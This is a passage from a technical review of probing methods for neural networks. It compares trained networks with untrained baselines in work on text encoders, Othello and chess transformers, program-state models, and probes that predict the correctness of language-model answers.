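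A better design shuffles labels within groups that share a surface cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether patching in a vector from a language model's written reasoning will succeed. Vectors from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position. The paper shuffles the success labels among vectors from the same position. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they were detecting more than position.

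The same idea would work for Nellessen's sums. If the labels were shuffled among equations with the same stated answer, a control probe could use only the size of the answer. If that probe also scored about 76%, size alone could explain the addition result. Measuring the effect of training would still require running the comparison on an untrained encoder too.

### Description length

Description length measures how much effort a probe needs as well as how accurate it becomes. Imagine that Alice has the vectors and their labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. In the version called online coding, she sends them in blocks. Bob can't predict anything at first, so each label in the first block costs log₂ *K* bits, where *K* is the number of classes. Both then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, and Alice uses its predictions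 to compress the next block. They retrain after every block. The total is

$$L=t_1\log_2 K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

where *t*ᵢ is the number of labels sent by the end of block *i*, *S* is the number of blocks, and *p*_θᵢ is the probe trained on those *t*ᵢ labels. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing, while a confident mistake is expensive.

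Suppose Alice has 800 validity labels for vectors from two encoders:

| Block | Size | Encoder A, bits per label | Encoder B, bits per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 200 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 400 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| **Total bits** | | **350** | **450** |

By the last block, the probes predict equally well and might have the same accuracy. Encoder B's code is still 100 bits longer because its probe needed more examples to predict that well. Zhang and Bowman saw the same kind of difference in that, with few labels, their untrained LSTM did worse than trained ones.

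Voita and Titov also used a variational code, which charges for the probe's weights directly:

$$L=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{p_\theta(y_j\mid x_j)}\right]+\mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\alpha)$$

Here α is a distribution over the weights that Alice and Bob agree on in advance, and β is the distribution after training. The KL term is the number of bits needed to describe how β differs from α, so a probe that needs many precise weights takes more bits to describe. On ELMo's word vectors, the random tags took 302 kilobits to send with the online code and the real tags took 173, even though accuracy had been higher for the random tags.

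They then compared ELMo with a copy that kept the trained word vectors but had random weights above them. The part-of-speech results for the first layer, with the online code, were:

| Vectors | Accuracy | Kilobits | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors only | 91.3% | 462 | 24.5 |
| Random layer | 95.7% | 294 | 38.5 |
| Trained layer | 97.8% | 192 | 58.8 |

Compression is the code length without a probe divided by the code length with one. Voita and Titov conclude that context helps the random network less than half as much as it helps the trained one. That is true in compression, but not in accuracy or bits. For the same two networks, the random layer fails to match 32% of the trained layer's total gain over word vectors in accuracy, 38% in bits and 59% in compression.

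The two codes can also disagree. In labelling phrases by type, the remainder (the part of the gain that the random layer failed to match) was 47% with the variational code and 88% with the online code. In deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing, the second random layer had a shorter description length than the second trained layer with the variational code (54.3 kilobits against 56.8), but a clearly longer one with the online code (65 against 55). These results suggest that the size of a remainder, and occasionally its sign, depends on the code. Voita and Titov found that the codes agree and that description length is more stable than accuracy, which holds well for their part-of-speech experiments.

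The online code also sums the whole learning curve into one number. Voita and Titov's last block contains half of the labels. On a hard two-way task such as swapped words, that block would supply much of the total, and an advantage limited to the first 1% of examples would hardly show. The learning curve is therefore worth publishing too.

### What the trained vectors add to the random ones

Subtraction can hide a real difference between two encoders, whatever the units. For example, a test set might contain 400 sentences, of which 200 are valid, 100 have two words swapped and 100 have a verb that doesn't agree with its subject. Suppose the untrained vectors reveal only the swaps and the trained vectors reveal only the agreement errors.

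| Sentences | Number | Correct with untrained vectors | Correct with trained vectors | Correct with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Swapped words | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Agreement errors | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| **Accuracy** | | **75%** | **75%** | **100%** |

Subtracting the random baseline leaves zero, even though the encoder learned to mark agreement errors during training. Hewitt and colleagues' conditional probing, which gives one probe both the trained and random vectors, would find a gain of 25 points. Agreement errors are closer to what most people mean by grammar, so subtraction would miss the more interesting part of the result.

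In their own case study, they similarly found that, after conditioning on word vectors, properties such as part of speech were accessible in deeper layers than earlier work had suggested. Deeper layers may lose some of the information that the word alone gives about a property but keep what the context adds, and an ordinary comparison of accuracies doesn't separate the two.

Conditional probing has a weakness when the baseline is a random network. The placeholder zeros give the probe nothing to use, but a second untrained encoder might improve it as well, since Amid and colleagues got higher accuracy from more random networks. A stricter comparison would be

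$$\mathrm{Perf}([B;\phi(X)])-\mathrm{Perf}([B;B'])$$

where Perf is the probe's score, *B* and *B*′ are vectors from two different untrained encoders, and φ(*X*) is the trained one. Both probes then have the same number of useful-looking inputs, and the same opportunity to overfit.

### The baselines a SONAR test needs

SONAR's token vectors, NLLB's training and Meta's later training could all contribute to the 93% on jumbled sentences, so no single baseline would show where it comes from. A proper test would compare that result with five alternatives, using the same sentences, probe and number of labels.

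| Baseline | How to build it | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Train a classifier on length, words and neighbouring word pairs | SONAR's lead shows signal beyond those surface cues |
| Fully random | Randomise every weight in SONAR's encoder | SONAR's lead shows the effect of all its training, including NLLB's |
| Embeddings kept | Keep SONAR's token vectors and randomise the layers above | SONAR's lead shows the effect of training those layers |
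| NLLB | Average the token vectors from the original NLLB encoder | SONAR's lead shows the effect of Meta's later training |
| Autoencoding only | Train the same architecture from random weights to reconstruct text | Its lead over the fully random encoder shows the effect of reconstruction |

The text-only classifier and the random encoders take little compute because they need no training beyond the probe's. Studies should therefore use at least 20 random draws, and should test the fully random encoder with weights at both their initial scale and their trained scale.

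The NLLB comparison needs more care because NLLB's decoder reads a separate vector for each token, so the model was not trained to make the average of those vectors a good summary of the sentence. If SONAR beat NLLB by a wide margin, the later training might have made validity easier to read, or just made the encoder better suited to averaging. Probing NLLB's token vectors before averaging would help distinguish these explanations.

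The autoencoding-only model takes the most compute to train, but it is the only one that tests reconstruction without translation. It has to start from random weights because NLLB's weights already reflect translation training. The models in Duquenne's comparison that combined translation with autoencoding can't replace it for the same reason. A smaller encoder of the same design would be a reasonable compromise if its untrained baseline were the same size.

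Suppose the fully random encoder scored 60%, the version with trained embeddings 70%, the autoencoding-only model 66%, NLLB 91% and SONAR 93%. Training would then account for 33 of SONAR's 43 points above chance, but only 2 of those 33 would come from training after NLLB. Reconstruction alone would add 6 points to the random encoder's score, so it would be a poor explanation for most of the 33.

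## Experiments on games, mazes and other sequences with exact rules

A program can decide whether a move in a board game is legal, so the labels involve no judgement. It can also produce a valid and an invalid game that differ by a single move, which removes many of the surface cues in the SONAR data. But nearly all the networks in these experiments learned to predict the next token, not to reconstruct their input. Knowing where the pieces are helps a network predict a legal chess move, whereas an autoencoder can reproduce a list of moves without working out the board. A large remainder in a game-playing network is therefore weak evidence about autoencoders.

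Most of these experiments also probe for the state of the game, such as which piece stands on which square, rather than for correctness. A linear probe might be unable to detect illegal moves even in a network that encodes the whole board.

### The board in Othello-GPT

Othello players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million random legal games, each written as a list of squares. They also trained probes to classify every square as empty, black or white. A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time.

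| Layer | Linear probe error, untrained | Trained | Gap | Non-linear probe error, untrained | Trained | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7% | 21.9% | 4.8 | 25.5% | 11.3% | 14.2 |
| 2 | 27.1% | 20.5% | 6.6 | 25.4% | 7.5% | 17.9 |
| 3 | 27.6% | 20.4% | 7.2 | 25.5% | 4.8% | 20.7 |
| 4 | 28.0% | 20.6% | 7.4 | 25.8% | 3.4% | 22.4 |
| 5 | 28.3% | 21.1% | 7.2 | 26.0% | 2.4% | 23.6 |
| 6 | 28.5% | 21.6% | 6.9 | 26.2% | 1.8% | 24.4 |
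| 7 | 28.7% | 22.2% | 6.5 | 26.2% | 1.7% | 24.5 |
| 8 | 28.9% | 23.1% | 5.8 | 26.4% | 4.6% | 21.8 |

Across 100 runs with different random seeds, the standard deviations were only 0.03 to 0.10 points, so chance doesn't explain any of these gaps. Li and colleagues don't say whether each run also drew new random weights for the untrained network. If only the probe's seed changed, the standard deviations don't include the variation between initialisations.

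The untrained scores probably reflect information about which squares are occupied. A square is occupied if it appears in the list of moves (the four central squares start out occupied), and random vectors preserve that information well. A probe that knew exactly which squares were occupied and guessed their colours at random would be wrong on half of the 47% that are occupied, or about 23.5% of all squares. The untrained networks do slightly worse than this, so they may give the probe little beyond a record of which squares players have used. Training mostly adds the colours, which depend on every later capture.

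With the non-linear probe at layer 7, training the network accounts for about 54% of the improvement over always guessing "empty", but it removes 94% of the errors the probe makes on the untrained network.

### Why the gap depends on the probe

In layer 7, replacing the linear probe with the non-linear one reduces the error by 20.5 points on the trained network and by only 2.5 on the untrained one. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board in a non-linear way. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the labels were the problem. Othello-GPT represents a disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, and getting from there to a colour takes another step:

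| The disc belongs to | Black to move | White to move |
|---|---|---|
| The player about to move | Black | White |
| The opponent | White | Black |

This is the XOR pattern again, so a small non-linear probe can compute the colour from the owner and the turn, but a linear one can't. When Nanda and colleagues relabelled the squares as "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe on the trained network scored between 90.9% and 99.6%, depending on the layer. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same range, 90.8% to 99.5%.

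So a linear probe's remainder of 7 points can result from defining the property in a form that is hard to decode linearly. The same could be true of validity in a text encoder, where nobody knows in advance which form would be easier to decode.

The relabelled result still needs an untrained baseline, and the one Nanda and colleagues give is hard to believe. Their linear probe on a random network is right on only 34% to 37% of squares, compared with 71% to 73% for Li and colleagues' linear probe. Guessing the most common state of each square at each point in the game scores 61.8%. A properly fitted probe should at least come close to that by using the move number, so the probe was probably fitted badly. Subtracting this baseline from the relabelled result would leave more than 60 points, much of which would be an artefact.

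### Chess with random weights

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two transformers on 16 million human chess games, one character at a time. His linear probes classified each square into one of 13 classes (empty, or one of six piece types for either player), with separate probes for White's and Black's turns to avoid the colour problem. Other probes classified players as weak (rated below 1550) or strong (rated above 2050).

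| Best linear probe | Untrained | Trained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, 8 layers | 75.0% | 99.1% | 24.1 |
| Squares, 16 layers | 74.7% | 99.6% | 24.9 |
| Player skill, 8 layers | 70.2% | 88.6% | 18.4 |
| Player skill, 16 layers | 69.3% | 90.5% | 21.2 |

The 75% is less impressive than it looks, because a probe could do fairly well without following the moves. At least half the squares on a chessboard are always empty, and many pieces spend much of the game on their starting squares. Consistent with this, the probe's F1 score on the untrained eight-layer network was 0.82 for empty squares and 0.66 to 0.68 for kings, but only about 0.48 for bishops. After training, all of these scores were above 0.98.

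The skill probe on randomly initialised networks became more accurate in deeper layers, which Karvonen couldn't explain. This is a reason to compare each trained layer with the same layer of the untrained network.

Nellessen's probes couldn't detect from SONAR's vectors even whether White still had a queen. But SONAR wasn't trained on chess games, so the contrast can't be attributed to its training objective alone.

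Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, also tried sparse autoencoders on trained and random versions of the chess and Othello networks. They scored the autoencoders on coverage and reconstruction. For coverage, they found the unit that best tracked each fact about the board, such as "there is a knight on f3", and averaged the F1 scores. For reconstruction, they rebuilt the board using only units that were right at least 95% of the time when they indicated a particular fact.

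| Measure | Random network | Trained network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Chess reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Othello coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Othello reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.87 |

Heap and colleagues found that automated interpretability scores barely differed between trained and random language models. Here the difference is very large, probably because the score compares each unit with the actual board. A unit that responds to one move is easy to describe and might score well on Heap's measure, but it won't reliably indicate where a piece stands ten moves later.

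A method's score on a random network also depends on how much the method relies on labels. A linear probe gets three-quarters of chess squares right on such a network, while the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction score is almost zero. The probe learns its directions from 10,000 labelled games, whereas the autoencoder learns its units without labels. The two scores aren't directly comparable, however, because reconstruction ignores empty squares.

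### Predictions fixed before training

In a set of experiments posted on LessWrong in 2026, the author trained small transformers on each of seven domains: Othello, Bach's music, routes through city streets, aircraft flights, sequences of permutations, mazes and web-server logs. The author then subtracted the score of a probe on an untrained network from the score on the trained one, averaging over five seeds. Researchers usually decide what the remainder means after seeing it, so the author published some predictions before training the networks.

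The author hypothesised that a network encodes a property only if it needs that property to predict the next token. Finding the next step through a maze requires the current cell and the goal, but not the starting cell. The author therefore predicted that training would add no more than 0.10 to a probe's accuracy at identifying the starting cell late in the route. Accuracy was 0.05 on the untrained network and 0.20 on the trained one, a gap of 0.152 before rounding, which exceeded the predicted limit.

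The author then weakened the hypothesis to allow for attention copying early tokens forward, and tested the new version on NASA web-server logs from 1995:

| Property | Predicted gap | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| Maze: starting cell | At most 0.10 | 0.152 |
| Logs: size of the first response | At least 0.10 | 0.168 |
| Logs: number of large responses so far | At most 0.10 | 0.291, or 0.220 after controlling for position |

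The second prediction held and the other two failed. The position control was necessary because the count tends to rise during a session, so a probe could estimate it from how far the session had gone. Training had also made position easier to read, which alone would have widened the gap. The author compared sessions at the fifth request and, separately, removed the part of the count that position could predict. The gap stayed above the threshold in both checks. The author chose them after seeing the result, but they make position a less likely explanation for the failure.

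These labels are exact, but neither a starting cell nor a running count is a correctness signal. The author also admits that the maze and log networks never had to pass a test of whether their next steps were valid. The only evidence that they had learned their tasks was a check for overfitting and their perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options a network is choosing between. For the logs, perplexity was about the same whether the training data were real or shuffled (1.54 to 1.58), so the network may have learned little from the order of the requests. The Othello network did have a validity test, but it chose legal moves only 82.2% of the time.

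Training on shuffled data is a useful extra baseline because it helps show whether a gain comes from the structure of the data or from training on anything at all, which an untrained network can't show. For routes through cities, training on real sequences improved the probe's score for location by 0.51 to 0.55, while training on tokens shuffled across the whole dataset improved it by only 0.01.

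### Program states and described situations

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, used two kinds of text whose outcome a program can compute. In Alchemy, a passage describes beakers of coloured liquid and then gives instructions to pour, mix or drain them. In TextWorld, a player moves objects around in a text adventure. The researchers trained a probe to predict the final situation from the vectors of BART and T5, two pre-trained language models they had trained further on these texts.

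| Everything correct about | Nothing has changed | Untrained | BART | T5 | Gain over untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One beaker (Alchemy) | 62.7% | 64.9% | 75.0% | 75.5% | 10.1 to 10.6 |
| All beakers | 0.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% | 14.3% | 7.2 to 13.9 |
| One object or pair (TextWorld) | 74.1% | 74.5% | 95.2% | 96.9% | 20.7 to 22.4 |
| The whole situation | 9.7% | 11.3% | 48.7% | 53.8% | 37.4 to 42.5 |

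The "nothing has changed" column is a baseline that ignores the instructions or actions. The untrained network scores at most 2.2 points above it, so its 64.9% for beakers reflects almost no tracking of events. The trained network's 10-point lead over the untrained one therefore makes up most of its lead over the baseline.

These results are also the closest in this group to reconstruction, because BART is pre-trained to restore damaged text. Without further training on either kind of text, BART scored 69.3% on beakers and 91.1% on TextWorld objects, 4.4 and 16.6 points above the untrained network. Denoising can evidently make a described situation easier for a probe to read, though plain autoencoding might not. Training from random weights on Alchemy alone gave 62.8%, slightly below the untrained network's score.

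Jin and Rinard (2023) used a different kind of baseline in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*. They trained a transformer to write short programs that steer a robot around a grid, given examples of the grid before and after each program runs. Probes then predicted the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle after each command. A linear probe scored 63.2%, a small MLP 79.1% and a larger MLP 82.3%.

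A strong probe might be running the program itself, using a list of commands stored in the vectors. To test this, Jin and Rinard changed the meaning of the commands and trained new probes to predict the resulting states. For example, "move" could now mean "turn right". A probe that only interpreted a stored list should learn the new meanings about as easily as the old ones. The new probes were less accurate, which suggests that the network had done some of the interpretation. This control tests what the probe contributes, so it complements a random-weight baseline but doesn't provide an untrained network's score to subtract.

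An untrained baseline could mislead here, because the probe predicts the robot's state during programs that the network itself generates. Early in training, the network generated nine "pick up marker" commands whatever the task, which made the robot's state trivial to predict. A fair comparison would feed the trained network's programs to the untrained one.

### Whether a move is legal

Othello-GPT predicts the next move by applying a linear classifier to its final vector. Its top choice is illegal only 0.01% of the time, so information about legal next moves must be linearly readable from that vector. Before training, the top choice is illegal 93.29% of the time. These two rates aren't a fair comparison of the internal vectors, because the untrained network's final classifier is random too. A baseline equivalent to probing an untrained network would keep the other layers random and train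 only that classifier.

Cao, Hindupur and Ba (*From States to Dynamics*, 2026) probed Othello-GPT for whether the move just played was legal. This is closer to Nellessen's question, and next-token prediction is less likely to make the network encode it, since every game it trained on was legal. They took randomly generated legal games and replaced one move with an illegal one, leaving the earlier moves unchanged. A linear probe on the layer-5 vector was 89.0% accurate on held-out games, with an AUROC of 0.942.

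The experiments did not include an untrained network, so it is unknown how much of the probe's performance depends on training. A control that compared two legal moves from the same position gave an AUROC of 0.49, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. Because both moves were legal, this control could not reveal a cue that separates legal from illegal moves in general. For instance, occupied squares cluster around the centre early in the game, so a probe given only the latest square and the move number might score above 50%. An untrained network would probably preserve both pieces of information.

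Cao and colleagues divided the illegal moves into those on occupied squares, those that trap nothing and those that would be legal only for the opponent. The probe was worst at recognising moves on occupied squares, with an F1 of 0.64, even though these are the easiest to catch from the text because each one repeats a square already in the list. This counts against a purely superficial explanation, since a probe relying mainly on obvious features of the move list should have done best on these moves.

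## Studies of answer correctness in large language models

A researcher can give a language model the sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney" and train a probe to detect that it is false. The researcher can also ask the model for the capital of Australia and train a probe to predict whether its answer will be right. Both probes test for a correctness signal, but only the second probe's labels depend on what the model answers, so they can differ for another model or for a second attempt by the same one.

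### What a random network can predict about a trained one

A researcher can record which of 1,000 questions a trained model answers correctly, then train a probe to predict those results from the vectors of a copy with random weights. The copy's vectors reflect only the text, so the probe can beat chance only if some feature of the text correlates with whether the trained model answers correctly. That feature is most likely how hard the question looks.

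Difficulty alone can produce an impressive score. Say the model gets 90% of the easy questions right and 30% of the hard ones, with equal numbers of each. Then 75% of the correct answers belong to easy questions, and 87.5% of the wrong answers belong to hard ones. Counting ties as half, a probe that detected only difficulty would have an AUROC of

$$0.75\times0.875+\tfrac12\,(0.75\times0.125+0.25\times0.875)\approx0.81$$

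It would still give no hint of which hard questions the model was going to get right.

A probe on an untrained network will detect a question's difficulty if it shows in the question's length or wording. If recognising a hard question takes some understanding, only the trained network's probe will detect the difficulty, which will increase the remainder left after subtracting the untrained baseline. A large remainder therefore shows that training made success easier to predict, but not that the vector contains anything about the answer itself.

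### Truth in a LLaMA with shuffled weights

An untrained baseline is better suited to probes for whether a given statement is true, because the labels are the same for the trained and untrained networks. A researcher reported this comparison for LLaMA-2-13B, a language model from Meta, in an online comment thread. The baseline was made by shuffling the values within each of the model's weight matrices, which preserves each matrix's mean and variance.

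The shuffle ran along the last dimension of each table, which could mean that every word vector got the same shuffle or that each got its own. If they all got the same shuffle, similar vectors would stay similar, because reordering two vectors in the same way doesn't change their dot product. The network would then resemble Conneau's random encoders, which kept trained word vectors. If each vector got its own shuffle, most of the similarity would disappear.

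The data were 1,500 statements about cities and 1,500 negated ones. The researcher trained probes on 80% of each set and tested them on the rest. Some probes scored below 50%, which puzzled other people in the thread. The researcher thought that truth labels probably worked like random labels for a probe on the shuffled network, so the probe had relied on individual words.

The split then turned those words into misleading cues. For example, ten statements about India, five true and five false, might be split into eight for training and two for testing. If the training set has five true statements and three false ones, a probe might learn that "India" means true, but both test statements are false. If the training set has four of each, the test set has one of each. A probe that relied on "India" would therefore score 0% in four out of nine random splits and 50% in the rest, averaging about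 28%. With 5,120 numbers per vector and only 2,400 training statements, the probe could easily memorise words in this way.

Subtracting a baseline of 40% that should have been 50% makes the remainder 10 points too high. One remedy is to keep related statements on the same side of the split. Participants in the thread suggested drawing both sets with replacement, which removes the bias but lets some statements appear in both.

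The researcher also tried 10,000 longer texts, partly to check that scores far below 50% don't occur with more data. Each text ended with a likely or unlikely next token, then "true" or "false", then "banana" or "shed", and the researcher used probes to predict each choice from the final token's vector. These labels describe which tokens are in the text, not whether the text is true, so the experiment tests the method more than the original claim.

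The thread is informal and covers a single shuffled network, but it fits the theory. Random vectors for "Chicago" and "Madagascar" contain no information about whether one is in the other, so an untrained network should be near chance on held-out facts, and nearly all of a trained network's score should remain after subtracting the untrained baseline. This holds only if the true and false statements don't differ in other ways.

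### *The Confidence Manifold*

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, probed 11 language models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. Their main test used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, each with correct and incorrect answers. They gave the model a question with one of its answers and probed the last token's vector. They kept all answers to a question on the same side of the train-test split. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.80 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.97 for Llama-3.2-3B.

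The answers are supplied, so the task is closer to judging a statement than to predicting the model's success. Pairing right and wrong answers to the same question rules out question difficulty as an explanation. The wording of the answers is harder to rule out. A probe given only the length scored 0.54, but length is only one cue. The correct answer to a question built on a misconception often has to deny something, so words such as "no" and "nothing" might reveal which answer is correct. Cho and colleagues also tested paraphrases, but four of their five versions only added a phrase such as "To be precise" before the original answer. A classifier trained on how often each word appears would be a better test of whether wording explains the result.

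The study has no untrained-network baseline. The nearest substitute is the input end of the trained network, where the three GPT-2 models score between 0.60 and 0.63, compared with 0.77 to 0.81 at the output end. Later layers clearly improve the score, but randomly initialised layers might provide some of that improvement too, as they did in Voita and Titov's work on ELMo.

Comparing models of different sizes helps more. The table gives AUROC for probes that Cho and colleagues trained and tested on the same dataset.

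| Dataset | GPT-2 (124 million) | Qwen2-7B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.732 | 0.901 | 0.169 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.579 | 0.953 | 0.374 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.546 | 0.897 | 0.351 |
| FEVER (factual claims) | 0.837 | 0.934 | 0.097 |
| HaluEval (invented answers) | 0.977 | 0.984 | 0.007 |

The HaluEval scores probably depend little on knowledge, because a tiny model from 2019 does almost as well as Qwen2-7B, which is more than 50 times larger. An untrained network might also score well there. SciQ and CommonsenseQA scores seem to depend much more on what a model has learned. The comparison is imperfect because Qwen2-7B was also trained to follow requests (instruction tuning).

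Transfer between datasets supports the same conclusion. Probes trained on TruthfulQA alone scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on HaluEval. Scores far below chance could occur if a cue such as answer length were associated with correct answers in one dataset and incorrect answers in the other. Training on several datasets raised the average score on held-out datasets to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the instruction-tuned models, but only to between 0.50 and 0.56 for the GPT-2 models.

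Cho and colleagues mainly claim that the signal occupies only 2 to 8 dimensions. They used the labels to find the directions most closely related to correctness, then varied how many of them the probe could use. GPT-2's score fell from 0.758 with three directions to 0.621 with 32. They take this to mean that correctness has a simple structure, but it also looks like overfitting, since each extra direction lets the probe fit more noise. A search guided by labels might also find a small set of useful directions in an untrained network, so the number of dimensions is not evidence that training produced the signal.

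The result most relevant to the second target is in an appendix. On CommonsenseQA, the detector scored 0.957 when Cho and colleagues supplied the answers to Qwen2-7B, but only 0.688 when the model chose its own. This is probably because the model assigns a low probability to most supplied wrong answers, which a probe can detect, but a high probability to the wrong answers it chooses itself. In a related test with supplied answers from the same dataset, Qwen2-7B was asked whether each answer was correct, and its probability of "Yes" scored 0.925. On supplied answers, the probe may therefore mostly detect what the model would have answered.

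### Predicting success before the answer starts

Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, tested whether a probe could predict success from the prompt alone. Qwen3-4B, a small language model from Alibaba, attempted 444 programming tasks and passed the tests on 40.1% of them at the first try. The probe used the vector of the last prompt token, before the model had written any code:

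| Input to the classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Model's vector | 0.881 |
| Model's vector with prompt length removed | 0.842 |
| Prompt length only | 0.657 |

To remove the effect of prompt length, Di Cicco fitted a straight line to predict each of the vector's 2,560 numbers from prompt length, and kept only the errors. This procedure, called residualisation, removes only linear effects. That is probably enough here, since more flexible models of prompt length did no better than the linear one. Length was therefore a small part of the signal.

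The probe may also have predicted task difficulty, which the length of a task's description doesn't necessarily reflect. The tasks came in easy, medium and hard tiers, and the study doesn't compare the probe with a classifier given only the tier. The probe may also have predicted the length of the solution, because Di Cicco stopped each attempt after 1,024 tokens. In a different study, on school mathematics, only 60.6% of answers counted as correct with a limit of 224 tokens, whereas with 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that software could read were correct.

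The stated interval of ±0.008 also understates the score's uncertainty, because it covers only variation among 50 random splits of the same 444 tasks. A standard approximation for the uncertainty from the choice of tasks gives a standard error of about 0.018, which is still far too small to explain the gap between 0.842 and 0.5.

No probe at this point can separate a good attempt from a bad one, because the vector depends only on the prompt and is identical for every answer the model might write. At best, the probe can estimate how likely this model is to solve this task. It is an open question whether that estimate is specific to the model or whether any competent reader of the prompt would make a similar one.

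Chiu and Liu (2026), in *Probing Functional Correctness in Diffusion Language Models*, have some evidence on this. A diffusion language model starts with an answer made up entirely of masked tokens and fills them in over many steps, 128 in this study. Its training, which hides tokens and rewards the network for restoring them, is also closer to reconstruction than next-word prediction is. They probed two such models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B:

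| Task | First step | Later in the process |
|---|---|---|
| Structured data (JSON) | 0.78–0.80 | about 0.04 higher |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.67–0.71 | 0.78–0.82 |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 0.75–0.76 | 0.84–0.87 |
| Science questions (ARC) | 0.61–0.67 | 0.71–0.75 |

At the first step, the model has only the prompt and a row of masks. Chiu and Liu trained another probe on the last prompt token's vector in Qwen-2.5-7B, an ordinary next-word model. This probe predicted the diffusion models' successes about as well on most tasks, and scored 0.74 on JSON. Qwen-2.5 hadn't written the answers, so its vector could only reflect the prompt. The comparison is weaker for Dream, which was built from Qwen-2.5, than for LLaDA, which was trained separately.

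Using the first steps to choose among five random seeds for each JSON task didn't improve the results. The early signal therefore seems to be about the question, not the particular attempt.

### Predicting success while the model reasons

Researchers can hold difficulty fixed by comparing attempts at the same question, because the attempts have different vectors once the model has written something. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) did this with Ouro, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. Each question gave a few facts and rules and asked whether a statement was true, false or unknown.

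An earlier version of the test probed the text just before the line with the final answer. Kirin later found that 56% of the answers had already stated the correct conclusion by then. The new test therefore used only the first 48 tokens of answers that hadn't stated a conclusion by that point. The probe scored 0.758, compared with 0.515 for a classifier given the probabilities the model assigned to its own words.

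Those probabilities turned out to be a weak baseline. The number of steps in the proof and the length of the prompt scored 0.686 on the same answers. Kirin then collected 1,164 new, harder questions and fixed the analysis in advance:

| Input to the classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Word probabilities | 0.530 |
| Word probabilities and features of the question | 0.681 |
| Model's vectors | 0.683 |
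| All of these | 0.734 |

The vectors added 0.053 to the stronger baseline, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109. This may be a slightly harsh test of the vectors, because the baseline's features included the correct option, which nobody would know for a new question.

Difficulty only partly explained the probe's performance. Given a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the right one higher in 74% of 73 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. But a classifier that only counted words and short runs of letters in the same text reached 75%, and a fine-tuned language model that read the text reached 72%. Ouro's vectors were therefore a convenient place to find the signal, but it could also be found in the text itself.

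An untrained Ouro would be an especially useful baseline here. Kirin averaged the vectors over all the tokens, so a probe could still recover much of the word counts from a network with random weights. If those counts are enough to reach 75%, a random network might also get well above 50%. The trained network's advantage over it could then be small, even with difficulty held constant.

The text seems to indicate how early the model will state its conclusion. In 78% of the 237 available pairs, the conclusion came earlier in the wrong answer. The probe was right in 76% of those pairs but only 52% of the others. The same test gave 53% on school mathematics and 57% on another version of Ouro, and both intervals included chance.

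A separate probe ranked finished answers, most of them from public datasets. Its accuracy at layer 8 rose from 0.40 on the first pass through the layers to 0.63 on the third, compared with 0.28 by chance. A probe trained on shuffled labels scored 0.35 on the first pass, for reasons Kirin couldn't identify, which left only 0.06 of the apparent 0.12 gain over chance. Testing an untrained looped network would show whether repeated passes through random layers also make the answers easier to rank.

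Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, trained a 3-million-parameter model on an arithmetic puzzle. The model has to combine some of six numbers to reach a target and can go back when a path fails. The study uses two labels. "Reachability" records whether the numbers left at each step can still produce the target, which a program can check from the text. The other label records whether the model's own solution turns out to be correct.

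The probes predicted the final result better than chance from early on, and their AUROC reached about 0.94 by the end. The later scores are less surprising, because by then the model has written most of its solution. A successful solution also includes a token that marks success, so a probe might easily read the outcome even from a randomly initialised network. Reachability in the middle of a puzzle should be harder to read from a random network, because it depends on exact arithmetic among several numbers. Nwadike and colleagues also found that none of the directions consistently improved the model's reasoning when added to its activations.

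In diffusion models, scores on mathematics, programs and science rose by about 0.08 to 0.11 as the models filled in their answers, but the answers also became visible, which may explain some of the improvement. Chiu and Liu trained a classifier on the output's length, format markers and chosen letter. Their probe beat it in seven of eight comparisons, by 0.12 on average. However, these features are simple, and a language model that read the unfinished answers might have closed more of the gap, as it did for Ouro.

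### Difficulty controls and untrained networks

The studies of pre-trained models differ a great deal in the alternatives they test:

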